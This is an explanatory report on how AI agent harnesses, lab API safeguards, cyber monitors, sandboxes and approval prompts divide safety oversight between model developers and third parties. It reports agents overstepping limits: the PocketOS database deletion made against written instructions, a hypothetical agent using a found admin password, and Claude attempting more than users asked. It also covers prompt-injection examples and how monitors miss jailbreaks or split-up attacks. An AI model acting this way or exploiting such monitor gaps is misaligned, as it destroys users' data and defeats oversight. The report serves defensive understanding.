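# Safety oversight of AI agents: control of the harness by model developers or by third parties

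## What an agent harness is and who can control it

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, using it and reading the result until it finishes the task or needs human input. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and offices use them to file expenses, answer customers and tidy up records. The model only produces text, so separate software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, carries out the commands in that text. The harness supplies the model's instructions, passes on its tool calls, keeps its context (the running record of the task) and applies permissions.

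Sometimes the company that trained the model also owns the harness. OpenAI makes the GPT models and Codex, a harness for programming work, and Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code. But another company, an open-source project or a single user can write a harness for a model that somebody else trained. Who owns the harness affects who can notice that an agent is doing harm, who can stop it and who can repair the damage.

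### The loop and its four components

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) uses an expense claim to explain the loop, in which a model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, whereas a chatbot answers once and stops. A user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model plans the steps (transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense, submit it) and works through them in order. Suppose the company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The model has no information about the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the user agrees, it updates its plan to reflect the policy and tries again.

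Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model does the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag any expense over $100. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. Without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent can access different data and do different damage on a corporate laptop than on a private phone. Anthropic observes that most policy debate concerns the model, although a careless harness or an overly permissive tool can expose a well-trained model to attack.

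Sources disagree about where the harness ends. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* defines it as the layer around the model that provides tools and manages context. An engineer writing for Red Hat, the open-source software company, calls that layer the "runtime" and uses "harness" for the instructions, custom tools and tests that a team adds to improve the agent's work. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report for the United Nations University, defines the harness more broadly as everything that mediates between model output and external action, including memory and recovery. The broad definition is more useful for discussing oversight, since a check on an agent could sit anywhere in this software.

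### What passes between harness and model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single step of the loop. The harness sends a request to the model through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model on someone else's servers. The request contains instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and an input with the user's message and notes on permissions and the working folder. OpenAI's server arranges these into a prompt and can add its own system message, which the harness does not control.

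The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, with some reasoning attached. In Bolin's example, the model calls for a command to print a file named README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the input and sends everything back to the model, so each request repeats everything before it. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of these calls. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call.

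This means a tool call is only a proposal. Course slides from UT Austin point out that nothing changes on disk until the harness acts. Some tools are exceptions, such as the web search that OpenAI's API provides. Whoever writes the harness can therefore add a check before it carries out a proposed call.

The exchange also leaves both the developer's server and the harness with incomplete records. The server receives the text of every command the model proposes and every result the harness returns, but only the harness can observe the machine where the commands run. The harness, in turn, may lack the model's full reasoning. Codex, for example, receives it only as a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt.

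### Three arrangements

In a first-party harness, such as Codex or Claude Code, one company trains the model and writes the program that acts on its output.

A third-party harness on a lab's API separates these jobs. The harness builder writes the loop, the tools and the approval rules, and buys access to a model from a lab. Several commercial coding tools work this way, as do open-source ones such as Aider and Cline. Cursor was the clearest commercial example until August 2026, when it announced that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had acquired it (Cursor, 2026). Cursor is now a first-party harness when it runs Grok and a third-party harness when it runs another company's model.

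OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, is a clearer case today. A non-profit foundation looks after it. In announcing the foundation, OpenClaw said it wanted to be "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral project that works with every lab's model. Its neutrality is somewhat qualified because OpenAI is a major donor and OpenClaw's founder now works there.

The remaining arrangement is a third-party harness on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without its developer. A model run this way need not send its developer any data. OpenClaw supports this arrangement too, and its documentation lists Anthropic's API, the cloud service Amazon Bedrock and a local copy of DeepSeek V4 among its model providers. Some open-weight models can run on modest hardware. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends the open-weight Qwen3.6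 27B for a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and smaller Qwen or Gemma models for cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes.

Users can move between these arrangements quite easily. In March 2026 Anthropic limited Pro and Max subscribers' use of Claude in open agent platforms. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) responded with instructions for moving the same agents to open models, either on a hosting company's servers or on the user's own hardware. A lab that restricts a third-party harness may therefore lose whatever visibility it had into some of that harness's users.

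Ownership of a harness is also a matter of degree. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness as open source and invites other companies to build it into their products. According to *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026), the host application can then control where the agent runs, which files and tools it can reach, and which actions need approval. Their sample application, a shipping dashboard called Relay, requires a person's consent before the agent rebooks a shipment. In a real product of this kind, OpenAI would have written the loop and the product's owner the consent rule. Anthropic offers a similar software kit, which it says runs the Claude Code loop inside other people's programs. Users can also run Codex on a local open-weight model by changing a setting.

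However, publishing a harness's code does not give others everything it relies on. Bonamy and Choi report that retained reasoning and context compaction (replacing a long history with a shorter version) raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The newsletter writer rickhigh notes in *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed* that both improvements come from settings on OpenAI's paid API, so a company that copies the harness still has to pay OpenAI to use them.

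Other parties also hold some control, so the labels "first-party" and "third-party" simplify what is really a division of labour. A cloud company such as Amazon may run the servers through which a customer reaches a lab's model. The user chooses permissions and can interrupt the agent. The deployer, the organisation or person who puts the agent to work on real systems, can add restrictions around any harness. OpenAI adds its own sandboxing (limits on what an agent can reach), automatic review and identity controls when it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw. Red Hat's engineer counts five layers from the computing infrastructure down to the model and gives each a different owner.

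### Four dangers

Suppose a shop asks an agent to delete old customer records from the live database that its website uses. "Old" means the customer has bought nothing for seven years. This could go wrong in four ways that oversight is supposed to catch.

Misuse is harm that the user intends. A dismissed employee whose password still works could tell the agent that every record is old so that it deletes them all. Misalignment is an agent acting against what its user or developer intends. If the database blocks the deletion, for example, the agent might find an administrator's password in another file and use it to delete the records anyway. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material the agent reads. A customer might have typed into the "delivery notes" field an instruction to copy the whole table to an outside address, and a vulnerable model might follow it. In a plain error, no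 one intends harm. The agent might confuse the date of the last login with the date of the last purchase, or the live database with the test copy.

The distinction matters because it affects whether asking the user to confirm an action can prevent harm. A confirmation prompt won't stop the dismissed employee, who intends the harm, but an honest user would stop a mistaken or hijacked agent if the prompt clearly explained what was about to happen. The cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a malicious deletion and a mistaken one may use the same command.

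It can be hard to tell whether an agent's failure is error or misalignment, as an incident in April 2026 shows. A Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) relates the chief executive's account. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a place for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, that held both the live database and the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, which would make it an error. But the agent also had written instructions not to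 run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked, and acting against those looks closer to misalignment. The instructions were text for the model to follow, and they did not block the command.

### The deletion under each arrangement

Return to the shop, and assume plain error: the agent has picked the wrong date column, so its command matches nearly every customer.

In Claude Code, the proposed command goes to a program that Anthropic wrote. In manual mode, the program asks the user before it runs a shell command. In automatic mode, a classifier that sorts actions by risk reviews most actions and blocks the dangerous ones. The user can also press a key to cancel a running command, but this is little help if the command takes only a second. If the command deletes the records, Claude Code cannot restore them. It takes snapshots of files before it edits them, but Anthropic's documentation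 states that it cannot do the same for actions on databases and other remote systems.

When a third-party harness uses Anthropic's API, the lab receives much the same text and the model returns much the same command. The model may still decline or ask a question, because its training applies in any harness. The harness builder's code then determines whether anyone has to approve the command. The lab will probably learn the outcome from the next request, after the command has emptied the table.

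If the shop runs the harness with an open-weight model on its own computer, the request stays on that computer. Depending on its training, the model may still pause before issuing the command, but its developer cannot see or interrupt the command. Any further check must come from the harness or the shop. If the shop rents servers for the model from a hosting company, that company handles the requests instead.

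The table assumes that the shop has given the agent a password that allows deletion.

| Arrangement | Who can see the deletion | Who can block it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party harness | The shop; the lab, through the requests to its model | The lab, through the model and the harness; the shop, through permissions | The shop or its database host, from a backup |
| Third-party harness on a lab's API | The shop; the harness builder, if its product reports back; the lab, through the requests | The harness builder; the shop; the lab, only through the model and the API | The shop or its database host, from a backup |
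| Third-party harness on a local open-weight model | The shop; the harness builder, if its product reports back | The harness builder, through its code; the shop | The shop or its database host, from a backup |

The last column does not change because recovery depends on a backup that the agent cannot reach, whoever owns the harness. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted, so a single call to Railway removed the data and the backups in nine seconds. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours. The OECD's entry records significant data loss, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

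### The case for lab control and the case for dispersed control

Those who favour control by the labs can point out that it lets one party enforce limits, watch for attacks and fix failures. A lab with its own harness can train the model to pause before a destructive command and also write the program that enforces the pause. It can look for attacks across many customers, while a single outside builder sees only its own. After an incident, it can correct the model, the harness or both without waiting for an outside builder. Anthropic says it defends against prompt injection in similar layers, by training the model to recognise attacks, monitoring live traffic to block them and having outside testers try to break in.

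The case for dispersed control starts from the risk of leaving control of the harness to one company. A flaw in a harness that everybody uses affects everybody, and a company that checks its own product may miss or excuse its faults. Red Hat's engineer does not trust the agent's runtime as a source of evidence about itself and would have a separate sandbox serve as a neutral recorder. Liu argues for harnesses that institutions can inspect and move between model providers, so that they are not stranded when a vendor withdraws a product or changes its terms. OpenClaw's principle is that an agent should answer to "you and you alone". Dispersed control can also draw on local knowledge. The shop, for example, knows which column holds the date of the last purchase and which old records its accountant still needs.

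## Safeguards the model developer applies through the API

When a third-party harness calls a lab's model through the API, the lab still controls the model, the servers that run it and customers' accounts. The lab can therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests, scan the text that passes through its servers, suspend accounts and ask users to verify their identity. These measures work with any harness, although OpenAI applies some of them differently to API customers than to users of its own Codex.

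OpenAI has described its safeguards against cyberattacks in some detail. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, rates how much a model could help an attacker. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with a rating of "Critical", which means it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

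Many of these skills are dual-use, meaning they help defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code. The request could come from the code's owner, who wants to fix it, or from somebody who wants to break in.

### Training that stays with the model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained the model not to destroy a user's work. Earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

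A customer who runs GPT-5.3-Codex in another company's harness still benefits from this training, because it changed the model. But OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool so that the model would settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Other harnesses lack those instructions unless their builders write similar ones.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model to respond according to the risk of the request:

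- **Low-risk dual-use requests** are educational or legitimate work that could conceivably help an attacker. The model answers them in full.
- **High-risk dual-use requests** involve techniques such as complex exploitation or scanning on a large scale. The model gives what help it can without the most dangerous details.
- **Harmful actions** include writing malware and stealing passwords from someone else's system. The model should refuse.

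Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't always work. Jailbreak tests measure how often a model refuses prompts designed to get around its training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still rephrase a refused request and try again.

Astra's refusals can also vary with the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model was trained on a second, stricter boundary that rules out most dual-use help. OpenAI applies it to accounts it considers higher risk. This requires OpenAI to know something about who is using the model, which is harder when the user reaches it through another company's product.

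### The two-tier cyber monitor

Because training can fail, OpenAI runs a separate monitor on the text going into and out of the model. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card describes a two-tier version. The monitor would check, for example, a request for a coding agent to write a program that scans thousands of company networks for a known flaw.

A small, fast classifier first checks only whether the text is about cybersecurity, so a request about a spreadsheet would normally get no further screening. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The scanning request is clearly about cybersecurity, so it goes to the second tier.

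The second tier is a reasoning model that uses OpenAI's risk categories to classify the request as low-risk dual-use, high-risk dual-use or a harmful action. Scanning thousands of networks probably belongs in the high-risk category. The monitor also checks the model's responses and tool calls, so it could catch dangerous code even if the prompt seemed harmless.

OpenAI can use the result to block the text, send the request to a less capable model or look more closely at the account. It keeps a record of strikes against each account and refers some cases to experts. It may warn the user, restrict access to the model's cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

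OpenAI tested the second tier on examples chosen to be hard. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were close to the line between low-risk and high-risk work. Cybersecurity experts labelled each example. Recall is the share of dangerous examples that the monitor caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. The last three rows of the table show what those rates mean for 1,000 flags.

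| | User prompts | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Precision | 37.1% | 24.1% |
| Correct flags per 1,000 | 371 | 241 |
| False flags per 1,000 | 629 | 759 |
| Dangerous examples missed for every 1,000 flags | about 106 | about 30 |

The 371 correct flags represent a recall of 77.8%, so there must have been about 477 dangerous prompts, of which about 106 were not flagged. OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, accepting that false flags would sometimes block low-risk work.

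These rates will differ in production, where precision could be higher or lower. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline cases, which should reduce mistakes, but it also contains far fewer dangerous requests, so even a very low error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose that 100 out of a million responses are dangerous and the monitor catches 90 of them. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false flags, and only 8% of all its flags are correct. At one in 100,000, it produces about ten false flags, and 90% are correct. The system card does not report the monitor's false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

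The monitor's recall is also uncertain. It may be higher on easy cases than on jailbreaks chosen because an earlier version missed them, but the second tier never receives dangerous text that the first tier fails to classify as cybersecurity. Attackers adapt too. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, found ways past the safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that the reasoning monitor needed further hardening.

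With precision this low on difficult cases, a single flag is weak evidence against a user, so it makes sense for OpenAI to look for repeated flags and have people review serious cases. But false flags give reviewers more to read, which can make real attackers harder to find. OpenAI lists this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem among the remaining risks. Another remaining risk is that an attacker could split a campaign into small steps that each look like low-risk work.

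On Astra, the two tiers still scan all conversations, but for some higher-risk uses OpenAI has added classifiers that run on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output while another check determines whether to block it. A third-party harness builder could scan prompts and responses itself, but it couldn't add this safeguard to Astra because OpenAI's API doesn't provide the activations.

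### Different consequences in Codex and the API

The same monitor can lead to different results depending on how the user accesses the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the current guide for API customers, says the API's cyber safeguards differ from those in Codex.

In early 2026, when the monitor classified a Codex user's activity as high risk, OpenAI rerouted the requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain access to the stronger model by joining a verification programme.

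At first, some users had no warning that their requests were being rerouted. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, reports that Codex suddenly became slower and seemed to behave differently on 12 February. The poster turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the server's reply. OpenAI later added a rerouting notice to a test version of the command-line tool and promised one for its other Codex products.

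OpenAI's rules for Codex and the API became more similar with GPT-5.6. In either one, a suspicious request can trigger an extra automated check, according to OpenAI's help page, and the response continues only if it passes. Codex displays a message during the check and may give the user the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. Too much risky activity can lead OpenAI to temporarily check every request from the account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity.

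If an API customer's suspicious traffic exceeds OpenAI's thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access to the model and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The suspension can cover a whole organisation. The guide mentions a seven-day period, and customers who need access sooner can contact support. For customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs OpenAI does not store, OpenAI can also reject individual requests. The error may arrive after part of the response has reached the harness.

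Rerouting keeps an agent working, but a user who doesn't know about it may trust the weaker model with work meant for the stronger one. An error is more transparent, but it can leave a task half finished, and the harness builder has to write code to handle it sensibly. The newer arrangement in Codex, in which a message explains the delay and the user decides whether to switch models, is probably best for the user. An outside builder could offer something similar, but OpenAI can't put the message in that builder's product.

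OpenAI monitors for misalignment with a separate system. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* shows that this system's coverage also varies, in this case with the type of API request the harness uses.

### The safety identifier

Codex users sign in with their own OpenAI accounts, but users of a third-party harness may have no relationship with OpenAI, since their requests often arrive under the harness builder's account. OpenAI therefore provides the safety identifier, an optional field the builder can use to identify which of its users sent each request.

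A hypothetical coding product runs on OpenAI's API and has 10,000 users, who together make 200,000 requests a day. One user wants to break into other people's servers and makes 60 of those requests, 50 of which trigger the cyber monitor.

If the builder leaves the field empty, OpenAI sees one customer with 200,000 requests, of which 50 (0.025%) look suspicious. Those 50 might be too small a share of the traffic to attract attention. Or they might pass a threshold, in which case OpenAI could suspend the whole product and 9,999 other people would lose access to the model. OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds, so a builder can't work out which is more likely.

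If the builder fills in the field, OpenAI can see, for example, that 50 of 60 requests from one user look suspicious. It can then suspend that user, after warnings and a human review, without interrupting other users.

The identifier doesn't need to reveal who the user is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that stays the same for that user. OpenAI recommends sending an identifier for products with individual users but does not require it.

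The penalties depend on the type of misuse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that for a clear violation involving biology or chemistry, the company blocks the user's identifier from its models completely and has no way to unblock it. A blocked user could return under a new email address. OpenAI leaves it to harness builders to prevent this, and suggests that they require a login and perhaps a credit card or identity document.

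The field is therefore only as reliable as the builder's own records. A product that lets people try it without logging in may send an identifier for each session, so a misuser who starts a new session looks like a new person. OpenAI also has no obvious way to recognise the same person in two products whose builders create their identifiers separately. It can link activity more easily across its own products. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned to let risky activity in Codex trigger extra checks in ChatGPT when the user has the same account for both.

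A gateway, a service that forwards requests to models from many labs, puts another company between the builder and the model developer. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns builders that requests without an identifier share a single identity when they reach the model provider. One person's misuse can therefore affect a builder's whole account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an identifier field that its gateway can pass on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

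Some third-party harnesses don't have this problem. If someone runs OpenClaw on their own computer with their own OpenAI account, OpenAI can already attribute the requests to that account. The problem is greatest for commercial products that serve many users through one account, and a conscientious builder can mostly solve it by sending the identifier. Doing so is also in the builder's own interest, because it protects their other customers from a suspension.

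### False flags and Trusted Access for Cyber

Security workers are especially likely to set off a cyber monitor because their ordinary work resembles an attack. They may need to study malware, break into a system with its owner's permission, or show that a flaw is dangerous enough to need urgent repair. Some have reported being flagged for purely defensive work, such as writing rules to detect malware.

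Users complained about GPT-5.3-Codex soon after its release. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused the company of taking the model away from people through false cybersecurity triggers and then demanding identification to give it back. A single post can't show how common the problem was, but OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its monitor would affect some legitimate work, and the test results above make that plausible.

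OpenAI's main answer is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI still monitors members' use and prohibits them from stealing data, making or spreading malware, or testing systems without permission.

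OpenAI recognised that not everyone would want to join. In *Cyber Safety*, it said it planned to check individual requests in most cases instead of restricting whole accounts. It has partly made this change with GPT-5.6, although accounts with a lot of suspicious activity can still face checks on everything they do.

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue relaxes some limits on OpenAI's general models, while Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to models with special cyber training.

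In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw) under the normal safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that simulated an attack to test a system's defences, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. So without approval, Astra is nearly useless for some kinds of defensive work. Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit, though. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks.

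An identity check is useful because it supplies information that the text of a request can't. The monitor may receive identical requests for an exploit from a bank's security team and from a thief. But vetting can fail. OpenAI concedes that a malicious person might gain trusted access, and that someone it has banned might return under a new identity.

A third-party harness can use Trusted Access, but approval for one harness does not automatically cover another. OpenAI ties Daybreak Blue to a particular user or service, project, model and product, so a researcher approved in Codex can't assume that the approval covers another harness on the API. OpenAI also bars companies with managed workspaces from extending their approval to customers, which could be a serious obstacle for a company that wants to sell a security agent built on OpenAI's models.

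Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve their most capable cyber configurations for separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

### Staged release through Codex

If owning the harness makes a powerful model safer to release, a lab might want to offer the model in its own harness first. OpenAI released models in this order twice in the winter of 2025–26. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's launch announcements and its *Changelog* (2026), which records new API features.

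| Model | First release | API release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex, 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026, 27 days later |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex, 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026, 19 days later |
| GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT and the API, 5 March 2026 | The same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | Within about a week, alongside ChatGPT and Codex |

OpenAI gave a fairly general reason for the first delay. *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) said the company was working to open the API safely "in the coming weeks". It explained that better cyber skills carried dual-use risks and that a gradual release would let OpenAI add safeguards and learn from the security community. GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached the High rating, but OpenAI was preparing for models that would.

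Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI delayed full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because it would have let customers automate the model at scale. OpenAI's monitoring also relied on knowing who was responsible for risky behaviour. In Codex, OpenAI could require users to log in and record strikes against each one. According to the system card, API customers with many users would be able to send safety identifiers once the model was available through the API.

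These delays show that a first-party product can help a developer release a model cautiously. OpenAI could test its monitor on real work, with users it could identify, before the model reached thousands of other companies' programs. The system card came out on the first day of the second delay, so it contains no evidence on whether those 19 days prevented any harm or improved the monitor. The delays also kept the new models out of competing harnesses for several weeks, which would have helped Codex commercially whatever OpenAI's motives.

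Later releases suggest that OpenAI doesn't need its own harness to apply safeguards. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that OpenAI applied cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 in both ChatGPT and the API, and the API received the model on launch day. OpenAI's help page shows that the API and Codex were ahead of ChatGPT with GPT-5.6.

Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI considers it more dangerous than any of the earlier models in the table. OpenAI staged the release by choosing which organisations got the model first. 9to5Mac reported that members of the Daybreak programme would get Astra first, as they had with GPT-5.6, before it reached ChatGPT subscribers and the API over the following days. The early users included Cognition, a third-party harness builder. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a Cognition executive says the company was adding the model to its coding agent,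 Devin, on launch day.

OpenAI was willing to release its first Critical model to outside harnesses at roughly the same time as to its own harness. It may no longer have needed Codex as a testing ground because its API safeguards had improved. By September it had added the activation classifiers and a dashboard that shows builders which of their users' requests it has blocked. It may also have decided that knowing who its customers were mattered more than owning the harness.

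OpenAI has since restricted access more tightly for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that it also rates as Critical and released through the API in November 2026. Customers need approval for a particular project and must list the internet addresses from which they will send requests. But OpenAI tells anyone building an agent for sensitive cyber work to check that each proposed tool call is within the approved scope before carrying it out, because the API's cyber safeguards do not check this.

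## Safeguards that only the harness can supply

The harness's settings control which files, networks and tools an agent can use and who has to approve an action first. A lab can block text that passes through its API, but without control of the harness it can't limit what a command does on somebody else's machine.

The shop from the first section, whose agent is deleting old customer records, could use several of these controls. A sandbox would limit which systems the agent's commands can reach, so an agent meant to practise on the test copy couldn't touch the live database. A network limit would stop the agent from copying the customer table to an outside address, even if the model followed an instruction hidden in a delivery note. Tool permissions could let the agent read records but not delete them. An approval prompt would show the deletion command to an employee before it ran, and automatic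 review would show it to another model. A log would help the shop work out which records it had lost, but it wouldn't prevent the loss.

Sandboxes, network limits and tool permissions don't rely on anyone's judgement at the time, so they block a forbidden connection however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. But if the agent has permission to delete records, they won't stop it from deleting the wrong ones because it used the wrong date column. An employee or a reviewing model might notice that mistake.

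A real sandbox has to restrict the program itself. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to rename some files and found a suspicious program among its instructions. The agent tried the program on copied files in a folder that it called a "sandbox", and eventually rejected it. But the program could write anywhere, and it left ten junk files in the real workspace.

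### Codex's default restrictions

Codex runs either in OpenAI's cloud or on the user's machine. In the cloud, OpenAI gives the agent an isolated container, which works like a separate computer. The agent can't reach the user's machine and has no network access by default. Set-up scripts can still use the internet to install the software a project needs.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of why the network limit matters. A user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The report contains a command that would send the user's latest changes to an attacker's server. Even if the model runs the command, nothing leaves the container when the network is off.

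On a local machine, Codex uses the operating system's sandboxing features, such as Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux. Commands have no network access by default and can edit files only in the current workspace (the project folder). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a second layer, the approval policy, which controls when Codex must ask before acting. Under the "on-request" policy, for example, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it.

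Users can loosen all of these restrictions:

| Restriction | Default | How a user can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Network access in the cloud | Off while the agent works | Allow chosen sites, or the whole internet, for a project |
| Network access on a local machine | Off | Allow chosen domains, or turn off the sandbox |
| File edits on a local machine | Current workspace only | Approve a command outside the sandbox, or turn off the sandbox |
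| Reviewer of approval requests | The user | Send eligible requests to a reviewing model, or turn off approval prompts |

OpenAI labels the setting without a sandbox "danger-full-access". A user who combines it with the approval policy "never" removes most of the harness's safeguards. The model's training and the checks on OpenAI's servers remain.

OpenAI launched Codex cloud with no network access, but loosened this restriction after users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose. Without a connection, for instance, an agent can't download a software package that it discovers is missing halfway through a task. Companies can use centrally managed settings to make some of these choices for their employees. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI does this for its own staff, so that everyday actions go ahead, riskier ones stop for review, and logs record what the agent did.

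### What other harnesses start with

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic considers its sandbox high-maintenance because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Claude Code therefore relies mainly on checking an agent's actions before they run, whereas Codex mainly restricts where an agent can act.

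A company that builds its own harness on a lab's API has to supply these protections itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises builders to run agents on isolated machines, separate users who must not share data, and allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. OpenAI can't tell from a request whether the builder has followed this advice. A builder can save some work by reusing the open-source Codex harness, or can run an existing harness inside a stricter environment.

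Outside builders can also add effective defences. *SafeHarness* (2026) added protections to three kinds of harness running the same model, DeepSeek-Chat, and the rate of unsafe behaviour fell by 18.7 to 22.8 percentage points. In the multi-agent harness, the share of completed tasks also fell, from 86.5% to 77.9%. The paper attributes this to blocking tasks that the agents would have completed unsafely.

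### Why approval prompts weaken with use

Users nearly always accept approval prompts, so the prompts may give them less control than they seem to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual actions. Plans may simply give users more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that users also read them more closely.

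Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Once in each session, a research company replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

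The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so 13.6% probably understates how carefully people guard a live database. Anthropic also published the figures to justify its new default. But the decline fits how habits form, since someone who has approved fifty harmless commands has learned that reading the next one will probably be a waste of time.

Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Other users write permission rules that are broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files and start other programs.

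A sandbox can reduce this problem by making approval prompts rarer. If Codex can edit and test code freely within the workspace, it needs approval only for actions outside it, so the user has more reason to read each request.

### Automatic review of actions

Auto mode, the automatic review in Anthropic's Claude Code, lets some actions through unchecked, including reading files and editing files within the project. It sends most other actions to a fast yes-or-no filter that blocks uncertain cases. If the filter blocks an action, a slower check reasons through it and makes the final decision.

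The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which could contain an attacker's instructions. In the shop, the reviewer would receive the request to delete customers who had bought nothing for seven years, followed by a command based on the last login date. It might detect the mismatch, but it wouldn't receive an earlier search result showing that nearly every customer matched.

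When Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

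Anthropic concludes that auto mode is much safer than having no checks but arguably worse than careful manual review. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

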